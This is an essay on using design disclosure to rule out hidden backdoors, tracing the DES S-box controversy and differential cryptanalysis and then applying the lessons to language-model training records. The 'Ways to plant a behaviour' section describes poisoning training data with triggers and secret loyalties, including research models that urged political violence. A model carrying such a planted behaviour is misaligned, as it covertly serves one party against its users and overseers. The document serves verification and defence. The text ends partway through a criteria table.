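# Explaining design choices to rule out hidden backdoors: from the DES S-boxes to AI training

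## Why an unexplained choice raises suspicion

A backdoor is a weakness or behaviour that someone secretly plants in a system for their own use. Cryptographers in the 1970s called it a trap door. Publishing every detail of a cipher, or every number in an AI model, does not rule out a backdoor, and outsiders can still ask why the designer chose those details. People first asked this loudly about the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 and whose designers kept their reasons secret until 1994. The same question now applies to language models, whose developers make far more choices than a cipher designer.

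### A cipher and one of its tables

A cipher is a procedure that uses a secret number, called the key, to turn a readable message into an unreadable one and back again. The procedure can be public as long as the key stays secret. The National Bureau of Standards' *Data Encryption Standard* (1977) describes a cipher that scrambles a message 64 bits at a time (a bit is a single 0 or 1) using a 56-bit key.

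In an exhaustive key search, an attacker who has a message and its encrypted form tries one key after another until one fits. DES has 2^56 keys, a little over 70 quadrillion, and the Bureau held that only trying them all would guarantee finding the right one. A hidden weakness is valuable because it shortens that search. Each key bit an attacker can work out another way halves the number of keys left to try, so ten such bits cut the work about a thousandfold.

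DES scrambles each block in sixteen rounds. Each round takes half of the block, 32 bits, and expands it to 48 bits by repeating some of them. It compares these with 48 bits drawn from the key, writing 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ, and splits the result into eight groups of six. Each group has its own S-box, a fixed lookup table that replaces the six bits with four. The round then shuffles the resulting 32 bits, combines them with the other half of the block and swaps the halves.

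Here is the first of the eight S-boxes, which has four rows and sixteen columns. The left half holds columns 0 to 7:

| Row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 4 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 14 | 2 | 13 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 7 |

The right half continues the same four rows with columns 8 to 15:

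| Row | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 13 |

Suppose the six-bit input is 011011. The first and last bits form 01, which is binary for 1 and selects row 1. The middle four bits, 1101, are binary for 13 and select column 13. The entry there is 5, so the S-box outputs 0101, which is 5 in binary.

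Most of the cipher's strength comes from these small tables. De Meyer and Vaudenay point out in *DES S-box Generator* that the S-box is the only non-linear component in DES. Every other step copies bits, moves them or compares them in pairs. A cipher built only from such steps would amount to a set of simple equations, and anyone with one message and its encrypted form could read everything else sent under the same key. The National Bureau of Standards described the choice of the S-boxes as "critical" to the strength of the encryption, but it published all eight without explaining where they came from.

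### How much room the designer had

Each full row of the S-box above contains every number from 0 to 15 exactly once. All 32 rows in the eight S-boxes have this property. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) states that the designer selected the S-boxes from all possible tables of this form.

Sixteen numbers can be arranged in 16 × 15 × 14 × … × 1 orders. This product, written 16!, equals 20,922,789,888,000, or about 2^44. The four rows of an S-box are independent, so one S-box can be filled in (16!)^4 ways, which is roughly 2 × 10^53, or 2^177.

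Most of these would make a poor cipher. IBM, which designed DES, imposed further requirements. De Meyer and Vaudenay found that 60,834,432 rows, about one in 344,000, meet the requirements that apply to a single row. Four such rows can be combined in up to 2^103 ways, though the requirements that link the rows to one another reduce that number. Good engineering rules out most tables but does not single out one. A designer's degrees of freedom are the number of different choices the designer could have made and still defended as natural.

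Freedom of this kind becomes dangerous when the designer knows something that outsiders do not. Suppose a designer has discovered a secret attack that works on one in a million of the tables that look sound. A table chosen at random is very unlikely to be weak, but a designer who tests n random candidates will find at least one weak table with probability 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^n, which is about 95 per cent for three million candidates. The designer can then publish a weak table that passes every test outsiders know how to run.

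An honest designer with the same secret knowledge would also search, but for tables that resist the attack. In both cases, outsiders see an unexplained table that is plainly not random. Their suspicion is reasonable, but such a table is weak evidence of bad faith.

### Four things a designer can publish

To answer the suspicion, a designer can disclose the component itself, the design criteria, the design rationale or the generation procedure. Each allows a different check, though people often call all of them "transparency".

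The component is the finished table, and anyone who has it can build the cipher, confirm that a device computes it correctly and try every known attack. But they can't try an attack that only the designer knows, or see which alternatives the designer rejected. John Scantlin of Lexar, a company considering DES to protect large money transfers, complained at the 1976 workshop recorded by Branstad and colleagues that his firm knew "how the algorithm works, but not why it works".

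Design criteria are the properties that the designer required of the component. De Meyer and Vaudenay list one of IBM's criteria as requiring that a change to a single input bit change at least two of the four output bits. The input 011011 gave 0101. Changing its last bit gives 011010, which points to row 0, column 13. The entry there is 9, or 1001, which differs from 0101 in two bits. An S-box has 192 such pairs of inputs, few enough to check by hand. Branstad and colleagues report that participants at the workshop agreed that publishing the criteria would make independent verification easier. However, passing such a check shows only that the table meets the published criteria. It doesn't show why the designer chose this table over others that meet them, or whether the designer also applied an undisclosed criterion.

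The design rationale gives the reason for each criterion. For example, one of IBM's rules is that, for any given difference between two inputs, at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs may produce the same output difference. De Meyer and Vaudenay explain that this hardens DES against differential cryptanalysis, which tracks such differences through the rounds. Outsiders can test that reason by building a version of DES that breaks the rule and seeing whether the attack becomes easier. If it does, the rule has a good purpose, but this doesn't prove that the designer had no other purpose in mind.

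The generation procedure is the exact steps that produced the component, in enough detail for others to repeat them. An outsider runs the steps and compares the result with the published table, entry by entry. This is the most demanding of the four checks, and it removes most of the designer's freedom to run a hidden search. The designer can still choose the starting values, the order in which the procedure tries candidates, and the rule for stopping. To reduce that freedom, many later designers took their constants from familiar sources such as the digits of pi, though a determined designer can rig this too. The DES standard included the S-boxes, and their design criteria were published in 1994, but De Meyer and Vaudenay still call the way the S-boxes were generated "a mystery".

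### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that the program multiplies and adds up on the way from input to prediction. Developers do not set the weights by hand. They gather data and cut the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A random seed, the starting value for a random number generator, determines the initial weights and usually the order in which the data arrive. The training program then predicts the next token in a passage, measures the error and changes every weight slightly:

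new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error for that weight

The developer must choose many training settings, including the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. The program repeats the step over trillions of tokens and occasionally saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They first trained the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, a stage called pretraining. Next, they did two parallel training runs of 100 billion tokens each on selected material, heavy in mathematics and programming. They then merged models and ran evaluations to decide which checkpoints to keep. A shorter stage of training on long documents followed.

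The team then fine-tuned the finished base model, training it on a smaller set of examples to give it particular skills and ways of responding. They tried four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours and spent about 12 more hours evaluating, merging and confirming a checkpoint. Next they trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. After the first release, they continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and released the result as a new version.

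Every step in this account involved discretion, even the choice of measures. Ettinger and colleagues used a clustering algorithm on 23,000 benchmark scores to group their tests by the ability they measure. They set the algorithm's threshold by hand, then moved a few tasks so that each group had a consistent format. They give sensible reasons for these choices, but another team could have grouped the tests differently and defended that just as well. Since the tests guide decisions about the training data, a different grouping could have led to a different model.

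The four kinds of disclosure carry over fairly well to this setting. The weights are the component. Target behaviours and test scores serve as the criteria, and a developer can give reasons for them. The generation procedure corresponds to the training record, which includes the data, code, seeds, settings and saved checkpoints behind the model. Some developers publish much of this. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) comes with checkpoints from every major stage, training configurations, data mixtures and code, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) includes a public list of every training dataset with its version and licence.

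A record can also be incomplete at its starting point. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on building fully open AI search agents, discusses an agent called DR Tulu, whose makers released its weights, training data and code. But they started from another developer's model, whose pretraining data and recipes are not fully available, so anyone retracing their work would have to take that model on trust.

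### Ways to plant a behaviour

A cipher designer who wants a weak table has to search for one. A model developer's task is easier, because they can teach the unwanted behaviour by example. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that succeeded the National Bureau of Standards, calls it data poisoning when an adversary controls part of the training data to carry out an attack. The attacker often wants the behaviour to appear only when the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. NIST's example is an image classifier that gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a small square of white pixels appears in the picture. For a language model, the trigger might be an odd string of characters or an ordinary phrase.

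Normal training is enough to plant the backdoor. The poisoner adds examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour and leaves the rest of the data unchanged. Training reduces the error on both kinds of example, so the final model gives normal answers to normal inputs and the planted answer to the trigger. NIST notes that a rare trigger works best because users seldom set it off by accident.

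Who can poison training data depends on the stage of training. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) observe in *AI Integrity* that an outsider can poison pretraining data by placing text on public websites, but cannot be sure it will survive the developer's filters. Fine-tuning data mostly come from private sources, so poisoning them usually takes inside access. An insider can also study the filters and write examples that pass. The developer's leadership has access to everything, and Banerjee and Aarne single out executives as a group that ordinary controls restrain poorly.

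A secret loyalty is a planted disposition to advance one party's interests covertly, with or without a fixed trigger. Banerjee and Aarne keep the term for models that scheme on someone's behalf across many situations, which they judge current models unable to do. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, describe a spectrum from the fixed-trigger backdoor to the general loyalty, based on how wide a range of circumstances brings out the behaviour. They built models near the narrow end, which encouraged extreme acts, such as political violence, when a user held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician if acted on, and otherwise behaved as standard assistants. The wider definition is more useful for judging documentation, since a developer's record ought to help outsiders rule out narrow loyalties as well as broad ones.

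### What the weights show

Each of the 64 entries in an S-box gives the output for one input. The 5 in row 1, column 13, for example, is the output for 011011. A reader can go through the entire table in a few minutes. Outsiders could therefore examine this part of DES completely, but that never settled the argument about the cipher, because the effect of eight tables over sixteen rounds is much harder to see.

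A model's weights contain no such part. The model that *Project Greenhouse* describes, still in training in October 2026, has 535 billion weights. A single weight has no meaning that anyone can look up. It slightly affects the responses to a great many inputs, and each response depends on billions of weights. Testing every input is also impossible. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^55 possible prompts of just eleven tokens, more than there are ways to fill an S-box.

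Banerjee and Aarne contrast poisoned training data with ordinary software, where programmers write explicit instructions and security tools can flag a changed line. The effects of poisoned examples mix with everything else the model has learned and leave "no obvious fingerprints". Cruder tampering is easier to catch. If someone sets weights to zero, the zeros are visible, and if someone adds random noise, the model's error jumps above the level logged for earlier checkpoints. The second check requires the log as well as the finished weights, and outsiders have the log only if the developer releases it.

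## 1973 to 1978: a published cipher with unpublished reasons

### How the cipher reached the public

In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) began work on standards for protecting the government's unclassified computer data. It wanted one cipher that every civilian agency could use. Smid and Branstad, who both worked at NBS, recount this history in *The Data Encryption Standard* (1988). NBS advertised for ciphers in May 1973, but the responses mainly showed that the public had little to offer. It asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, to evaluate any cipher that arrived, or to supply one if none did.

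A second advertisement in August 1974 brought a submission from IBM. The company had started researching ciphers in the late 1960s under Horst Feistel, whose work produced a system called Lucifer. Walter Tuchman later led the team that developed DES. NBS sent the cipher to NSA for evaluation and asked IBM to license it free of royalties. On 17 March 1975, NBS printed the whole algorithm in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

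NBS had few sources of advice outside NSA. In a briefing paper that Branstad and colleagues reprint, NBS counted fewer than 50 cryptographic researchers who worked elsewhere. But NSA also had an interest in the outcome. Whitfield Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls hearing in the autumn of 1974 that Lucifer was about to become a national standard. He reasoned that NSA would not want a strong cipher in general use, because it might no longer be able to read the messages, but that it would be disgraced if it endorsed a weak one and someone found out.

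The Federal Register notice contained everything an engineer needed to build the cipher, because NBS required that security depend on the secrecy of the key and not of the algorithm. But IBM and the government withheld the design criteria for the S-boxes, the attacks IBM had tried on the cipher, and the methods NSA had used to evaluate it.

### The length of the key

When Diffie read the notice, he suspected the key before the S-boxes. He first estimated that a machine to find a DES key in a week would cost $650 million. He and Martin Hellman, a professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, then lowered the estimate to $20 million for a machine that would take one day. Hellman wrote to NBS in October 1975. As Smid and Branstad quote him, he thought DES "probably secure against commercial assault" but feared that an intelligence agency could break it.

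Their machine would have a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. That makes 10^12 keys a second, so the time to try all of them is

2^56 ÷ 10^12 ≈ 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours.

On average, the search would find the right key in half that time. Meissner (1976), in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*, records that Diffie and Hellman estimated the cost at about $5,000 per key. At that price, the machine would pay for itself after finding 4,000 keys, which would take about four and a half years of continuous running.

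Adding eight bits to the key would multiply the work of breaking the cipher by 256, raising the price of a machine that could do it in a day from $20 million to about $5 billion. Removing eight bits would lower the price to about $80,000. Hellman and Diffie argued that even an intelligence agency could not afford to break the longer key, while almost any organisation of reasonable size could break the shorter one.

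NBS held a workshop on the question on 30 and 31 August 1976. It invited engineers from computer and chip companies to work out how they would build a key-search machine, and they came back with six designs:

| Design | Ready by | Cost, $ million | Time to try every key | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing supercomputer, modified | 1978 | 9–11 | 23–91 years | not given |
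| Future supercomputer, modified | 1982 | 10–12 | 5–12 years | 60–70% |
| Standard chips in parallel | 1979 | 4 | 9 years | 70% |
| Fast pipelined processors | 1982 | 13.5 | 3 months | 60% |
| Superconducting switches | 1990 | 50 | 1 day | 10% |
| A million custom chips | 1990 | 72 | 1 day | 10–20% |

The engineers used the million-chip design to estimate the cost of the Stanford idea. They priced the chips at $50 each and expected the machine and its cooling to draw 12 megawatts, compared with the 400 kilowatts Diffie had allowed. Their figures made a one-day search look remote, but the pipelined design would have found any key within three months, for less money than the figure Hellman had given. That is too slow to interfere with a bank transfer, but many records stay sensitive for longer.

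Diffie and Hellman wanted a key of 128 to 256 bits, and Diffie pointed out that only about a fifth of the circuitry depended on the key. The chip makers answered that DES was already about as much as they could fit on one chip, and that a longer key might delay production by a year or two. At a second workshop in September, the mathematicians' consensus was that 56 bits was acceptable, 64 would have been better and 48 would have been too few. Hellman told the workshop he had information that NSA had set the key size.

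According to Smid and Branstad, potential users thought the key would be adequate for 10 to 15 years, which was a reasonable guess. Diffie describes a 1993 design, never built, that would have found a key every three hours for under a million dollars. By 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had a working machine that could find a key in days. Diffie and Hellman were right that the margin was thin and that falling chip prices would remove it.

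Both sides could argue about key length using public facts. Anyone could calculate the number of possible keys, and engineers who disagreed about the price of a chip could compare figures. Nobody outside IBM and the government could argue about the S-boxes this way, because the reasons for their design were unpublished.

### The workshop of September 1976

Forty-two people from government, industry and universities met at NBS on 21 and 22 September to discuss the mathematics of the cipher. Branstad and colleagues recorded the exchanges speaker by speaker. Neil Sloane, a mathematician at Bell Labs, remarked that the S-boxes looked constructed rather than random. Tuchman agreed, and said IBM had chosen them by criteria that made the cipher stronger. A large set of S-boxes met the criteria, he said, and IBM took the ones that needed the smallest circuits.

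John Scantlin of Lexar asked what the criteria were. Tuchman said that when IBM applied for permission to export the cipher, it discovered that it had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles". NSA had asked the company not to reveal them. Hellman later asked whether IBM's attacks on its own cipher were classified too, and Tuchman said yes.

Tuchman described IBM's analysis of DES instead of giving the reasons for its design. He said IBM had spent 17 man-years on the analysis, with help from outside consultants, and had found no short cut or trap door. He urged the critics to work on the problem until they were as frustrated as his team. This was relevant evidence, but it came from the company under suspicion, and nobody in the room could inspect the work. Outsiders could not tell how much of the 17 man-years had gone into attacks that would have exposed the kind of weakness the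 critics feared.

Sloane wanted the S-boxes generated at random. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, asked why IBM could not pick them out of a hat. A designer who draws tables by lot in public cannot deliberately choose a weak one. Robert Morris, also of Bell Labs, disagreed sharply with Sloane and said that well-designed S-boxes must be significantly better than random ones. Herbert Bright, a computer security consultant, added that short random sequences can also have trap doors.

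Morris had the stronger technical argument. Randomly chosen tables would almost certainly have failed IBM's requirements, which very few rows meet, and would have been weaker against an attack the public did not learn about until 1990. Even so, Morris said he was shocked by the designers' reluctance to discuss the S-boxes and wanted the information released.

Under one proposal, NBS, IBM and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) would each have supplied a set of S-boxes, and the standard would have used their exclusive-or, the bit-by-bit comparison that DES also uses to mix data and key. If one party had filled in its tables at random and the others had fixed theirs without seeing the random ones, the combined tables would also have been random, whatever the others had intended.

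The proposal would have either produced the random tables that Morris objected to or spoiled three good designs, because the exclusive-or of well-designed tables may not be well designed. Two identical rows, for example, combine to give only zeros. Whoever published last could also have seen the other tables and chosen its own to produce any result it wanted. The workshop did not take the proposal further.

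Julian Bigelow of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who chaired the meeting, said the design principles did not seem relevant, since the algorithm was fully specified, and he called the idea of a trap door foolish. Seymour Jeffery of NBS told the critics that it was improper to assume impropriety without evidence, and that if something was wrong with the S-boxes, they should say what it was.

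Bigelow's position holds for anyone who wants to build the cipher, because a full specification lets two companies make compatible equipment. But the specification doesn't help a bank judge whether the cipher is strong. Jeffery's challenge was partly fair, since the critics had no attack to show. But it left them to prove a weakness that, if it existed, would have been designed to escape their notice. Meanwhile, the people who knew the reasons for the tables had been instructed not to disclose them.

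Hellman and Diffie objected on principle to a federal standard with classified reasons behind it. Hellman also asked IBM to publish its failed attacks, and this request had wide support. Even Bigelow reported a consensus that users should have a list of the attacks DES had survived, with the effort spent on each and an explanation of why each failed. Such a list would have let outsiders see which attacks IBM had considered and look for others it had missed, but NSA's request for secrecy kept IBM from publishing one.

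Most participants nevertheless accepted Tuchman's assurance that IBM had chosen the S-boxes to strengthen the cipher, and the meeting favoured adoption. Hellman was willing to agree that DES was probably the best standard available at the time, though he still wanted the classified material released. NBS published the standard unchanged on 15 January 1977.

### What outsiders found in the tables

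Some critics had already tried to work out the reasons. Hellman, Diffie and five colleagues analysed DES in August 1976. Lexar and a team at Bell Labs also studied it, and Scantlin handed out Lexar's study at the workshop. None of them broke the cipher. According to Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Lexar and Bell Labs both found features they could not explain, and the Bell Labs team said the S-boxes might contain hidden trapdoors.

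The analysts looked first for an S-box that was affine, meaning that each output bit is an exclusive-or of some of the input bits, possibly flipped. If all eight were affine, DES would have no non-linear step left and would be easy to break. They found none. But they did find that the S-boxes resembled affine tables more than random ones would, and the fourth, called S4, had an especially odd structure. This is its left half:

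| Row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 13 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 13 | 8 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 13 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 13 | 8 |

A single rule turns each entry in row 0 into the entry directly below it in row 1. The rule swaps the first bit of the four-bit entry with the second and the third with the fourth, then inverts the middle two. For example, 7 is 0111 in binary, which becomes 1011 after the swaps and 1101, or 13, after the inversion. The same rule turns row 2 into row 3.

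Row 2 also follows from row 0, by reversing the order of the eight entries and swapping the first two bits of each with the last two. The last entry, 10, is 1010 in binary and stays 10. The entry before it, 9, is 1001 and becomes 0110, or 6, so row 2 begins with 10 and 6. Both rules also work in the right half of the table, so anyone who has the first row can write out the other three. Lexar described S4 as 75 per cent redundant.

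Chance does not explain this pattern. In a table with four random rows, the probability that the rule linking rows 0 and 1 also links rows 2 and 3 is 1 in 16!, or about 1 in 21 trillion. Either someone wanted the pattern or it was a by-product of another design goal. Tuchman had said that IBM preferred small circuits, which is one possible reason for the pattern, since a table whose rows repeat one another may need less circuitry. This explanation was plausible, but outsiders had no way to confirm it.

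### Two keys for the price of one

The analysts did find one clear flaw, and it reduced the cost of a key search by nearly half. Write E(k, p) for the encryption of a block p under a key k, and ¬p for the block p with every bit flipped. For every key and every block in DES,

E(¬k, ¬p) = ¬E(k, p).

In DES, flipping all the bits of both the key and the message flips all the bits of the result. This complementation property comes from the way each round mixes data with the key. For example, if the six data bits going to the first S-box are 110010 and the key bits are 101001, their exclusive-or is 011011 and the S-box returns 0101. If all these data and key bits are flipped, the data become 001101 and the key bits 010110. Their exclusive-or is still 011011, so the S-box returns 0101 again.

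The round then combines the S-box output with the other half of the block. If the four corresponding bits in that half are 0011, the result is 0110. In the flipped version they are 1100, and the result is 1001, which is 0110 with every bit flipped. The same thing happens in each of the sixteen rounds, so the final output of the flipped version is the original output with every bit flipped.

An attacker who wants to use this needs the encrypted forms of two messages, P and ¬P, under the same unknown key K. Call them C1 and C2. The search then goes as follows:

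1. Choose a trial key k whose first bit is 0, and compute X = E(k, P).
2. If X equals C1, then k is probably the right key.
3. If X equals ¬C2, then ¬k is probably the right key, because ¬X is what ¬P would give under ¬k.
4. Otherwise discard both keys and choose another.

Each encryption tests two keys. Every key that begins with 1 is the flipped version of one that begins with 0, so the attacker needs at most 2^55 encryptions instead of 2^56. The extra comparisons take a little time, so the Stanford machine would finish in slightly over ten hours instead of twenty.

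An attacker also has to obtain the matching pair, which is easy if they can choose what the victim encrypts. Sometimes it is possible even if they can't. For example, an idle line that sends 010101… can supply both messages, because shifting the pattern by one place flips every bit.

Scantlin took the discovery of the complementation property as a sign that larger reductions in the key search would follow. The consensus among his colleagues at the workshop was that recovering 8 to 10 bits of the key would be significant, but recovering 1 or 2 would not. The property reduces the search by only one bit. It was also poor evidence about the S-boxes, because flipping every bit of the plaintext and key leaves the S-box inputs unchanged. The property would therefore hold whatever numbers IBM had put in the tables.

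### NSA's comments on the Lexar study

NBS sent Lexar's paper to NSA and received written comments on 23 June 1977. Branstad and colleagues printed them that September, eight months after DES became a standard. NSA had gone through the paper page by page and put a short reply beside each observation. Its replies to some of the remarks on the S-boxes were:

| What Lexar observed | NSA's reply |
|---|---|
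| No S-box is affine | S-box design criterion |
| Changing one input bit changes at least two output bits | S-box design criterion |
| Changing the two middle input bits together always changes at least two output bits | S-box design criterion |
| Certain pairs of rows never have the same entry in the same column | S-box design criterion |
| S4 is 75 per cent redundant | Interesting structure, no weakness discovered |
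| Some S-boxes have a curious complementation structure | Interesting structure, no weakness discovered |
| S8 has a curious structure | Interesting structure, no weakness discovered |

NSA had asked IBM to keep the criteria secret, and NBS had announced that the government would not publish them. But NSA confirmed several of the criteria with these labels. Readers could now tell which features the designer had required and which had appeared without being required.

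The confirmed criteria were also simple to test. The third, for example, can be tested with the input 011011, for which the first S-box gives 5, or 0101. Changing the input's two middle bits gives 010111, which corresponds to row 1, column 11. The entry there is 11, or 1011, which differs from 0101 in three bits. The fourth criterion needs no separate test, because the row pairs that Lexar listed are those whose inputs differ in a single bit, and the second criterion already guarantees that the entries for such inputs differ.

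NSA also hinted at how the S-boxes were generated. Lexar had suggested that randomly chosen S-boxes were as good as any, and NSA replied that the S-boxes "were randomly chosen, then tested to meet design criteria". This is compatible with Tuchman's statement that they were certainly not random, because IBM could have generated candidates at random, rejected those that failed the criteria, and kept the ones with the smallest circuits. Nobody published the candidates, the order in which IBM tried them or the measure of circuit size, so outsiders could not repeat the search.

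Elsewhere NSA wrote as if it were evaluating someone else's work. It said that some of the structure "may be caused by chip layout constraints or by computer program anomalies", and that one step in the selection of key bits was "probably" done for engineering convenience. This wording fits the official account, in which IBM designed the cipher and NSA only assessed it, but it is weak evidence because NSA could have written the same thing if it had done more.

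In other replies, NSA conceded that one regularity in S4 could have been a problem if the shuffle of bits after the S-boxes had not dealt with it. It said much the same about the selection of key bits. An analyst who examined the tables without understanding the steps around them could therefore mistake a harmless pattern for a dangerous one, or the reverse.

NSA's list of criteria omitted IBM's limit on repeated output differences, which protects against differential cryptanalysis. IBM had built in safeguards of this kind from the start, but the public did not learn of them until 1994, when Coppersmith described them in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. A reader in 1977 could confirm the criteria that NSA had disclosed, but could not tell how many were missing.

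### The official answers

NBS had promised to answer the workshop's main questions in writing. The first was whether a standard could properly rest on classified design principles. NBS replied that the government always classifies the design criteria of its own cryptographic systems. IBM's criteria overlapped with those, so neither the government nor IBM would publish them. NBS held that it could issue a standard without publishing all its design criteria if the standard was useful, competitors had an equal chance to use it, and the text was explicit enough for people to adopt.

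DES met those conditions, but they concern building and selling equipment, and the critics had asked how a buyer could judge the cipher's security. NBS answered that a cipher is good if no known method of finding the key is easier than trying every key, and that DES qualified. But NSA knew far more about codebreaking than the public did, so it could know of an easier method that the public didn't, and NBS depended on NSA for its evaluation.

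By then the dispute had reached Congress. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) summarises in four pages a longer study that stayed classified. Committee staff interviewed scientists and engineers, including representatives of NSA, NBS and IBM, and analysed more than 200 pages of documents. Among other allegations, they examined whether NSA had tampered with the algorithm to create a trap door that only it could use, and whether it had forced IBM to shorten the key.

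The committee concluded that NSA "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way" and that IBM had invented the cipher and made all the decisions about it. But the committee also found that NSA had convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient, and had "indirectly assisted in the development of the S box structures". By this account, Hellman's information about the key was partly right, because NSA had argued for the reduced length, although it had not imposed it. Most of the scientists the committee consulted thought DES was more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

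The committee also looked into claims that NSA had intimidated researchers. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, whom press reports identified as an NSA employee, had warned the IEEE that some of its members' discussions and publications might violate export regulations. The committee found that he had acted on his own and that the government had not harassed anyone, but it said that vague federal rules created uncertainty that was bad for scholarly work. This uncertainty mattered for DES because independent analysis by those scholars was the main check on a cipher whose designers would not explain their design choices.

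Readers without a security clearance could not read the interviews, see which scientists had formed the majority or learn what evidence the committee had for ruling out tampering. Even among the few details they could check, there were errors. The committee dated the second workshop to September 1977, a year late, and wrongly described the S-boxes as the part of the algorithm that "governs the iterative process". These errors don't discredit the conclusion, but they suggest that its authority came from the committee's access to people and papers rather than from any technical examination of the S-boxes.

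The committee's account of the S-boxes is also hard to reconcile with what IBM had said. Tuchman had told the workshop that IBM alone was responsible for the algorithm, and NSA had described its own part as evaluation. The committee did not explain what it meant by indirect assistance, which could mean anything from comments on a finished design to advice on which tables to avoid.

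## 1990 to 1994: the attack that explained the S-boxes

The dispute of the 1970s stalled because outsiders could see the S-boxes but had no attack they could use to tell a good table from a bad one. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) described such an attack. It works on many ciphers, and its success against DES depends on the exact numbers in the S-boxes. The book *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) reports that shortly before it went to press, Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, revealed that the team had known about the attack since 1974 and had built the S-boxes to resist it. Coppersmith published the design criteria in 1994.

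### Why the key drops out

An attacker who tries to follow a single message through DES soon gets lost, because every round mixes unknown key bits into the data just before the S-boxes. Differential cryptanalysis follows two messages at once and looks only at where they differ. Write ⊕ for the exclusive-or, so that the difference between two values a and b is a ⊕ b. Mixing the same key bits k into both values leaves their difference unchanged:

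(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

Suppose the six data bits headed for the first S-box are 000001 in one message and 110101 in the other, a difference of 110100. If the key bits are 100011, the S-box receives 100010 and 010110, which also differ by 110100. An attacker without the key can't tell which two entries the S-box will return, but knows how the S-box's two inputs differ.

The steps that copy, shuffle and combine bits also change differences predictably. Only the S-boxes add uncertainty, and they add less than they would if their output differences were evenly spread. For example, the 64 possible inputs to the first S-box form 32 pairs with the difference 110100. With an even spread, each of the 16 possible output differences would occur for two pairs. In fact only eight of them occur, and 0010 occurs for 8 of the 32 pairs, so an attacker who guesses 0010 will be right one time in four.

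This unevenness also lets an attacker recover key bits. In the example, the S-box returns 1 and 12, or 0001 and 1100, which differ by 1101. Suppose the attacker knows the data bits and this output difference. Only four pairs of inputs with the difference 110100 produce 1101, and each pair is consistent with two keys, since either message could have supplied either input. That leaves eight possible values for the six key bits instead of 64. Biham and Shamir then take a second pair of messages, with the data bits 100001 and 010101 and the output difference 0011, which leaves six values. Only 010111 and 100011 appear on both lists, and the attacker can use a third pair with a different input difference to distinguish them.

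### Following a difference through the rounds

In the full cipher, the attacker sees what goes in and what comes out but nothing in between. To use the method on the last round, they have to predict the difference that arrives there from the earlier ones. Call the two halves of the block before a round m₀ and m₁, where m₁ is the half that goes through the S-boxes. The round computes a new half m₂ = m₀ ⊕ f(m₁), where f stands for the expansion, the key, the S-boxes and the shuffle. With Δ for the difference between the two messages at any point, this becomes

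Δm₂ = Δm₀ ⊕ Δf.

If the attacker can guess Δf, they know Δm₂ and can move on to the next round.

An S-box is active in a round if its two inputs differ. An inactive S-box returns the same output twice, so the attacker can predict its output difference with certainty. An active S-box produces the predicted difference only with some probability, and the probability of a whole pattern of differences is roughly the product of these probabilities.

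The attack then runs as follows:

1. Find a pattern of differences that is likely to hold through most of the rounds.
2. Choose many pairs of messages with the starting difference, and get the victim's machine to encrypt them.
3. Discard the pairs whose encrypted forms could not have come from the pattern.
4. Work out which keys each remaining pair suggests.

Pairs that follow the pattern all suggest the right key, while the others suggest keys more or less at random. The 1990 version of the attack took the key suggested by the most pairs to be the right one.

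A designer who knows this can defend against the attack by making each active S-box less predictable or by forcing more S-boxes to be active, and IBM did both.

### The eleven criteria

Some of the criteria concern how the S-boxes overlap. The eight S-boxes sit side by side in a ring, and each reads six neighbouring bits of data. It shares the first two with the S-box on its left and the last two with the S-box on its right. The middle two are its own. The criteria that Coppersmith published are, in plain words:

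| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| S-1 | Each S-box has six input bits and four output bits, the largest size that let DES fit on one chip in 1974 |
| S-2 | No single output bit is close to an exclusive-or of input bits; any such combination should match it for about half of all inputs |
| S-3 | For any fixed first and last input bits, the sixteen settings of the middle four bits give each output exactly once |
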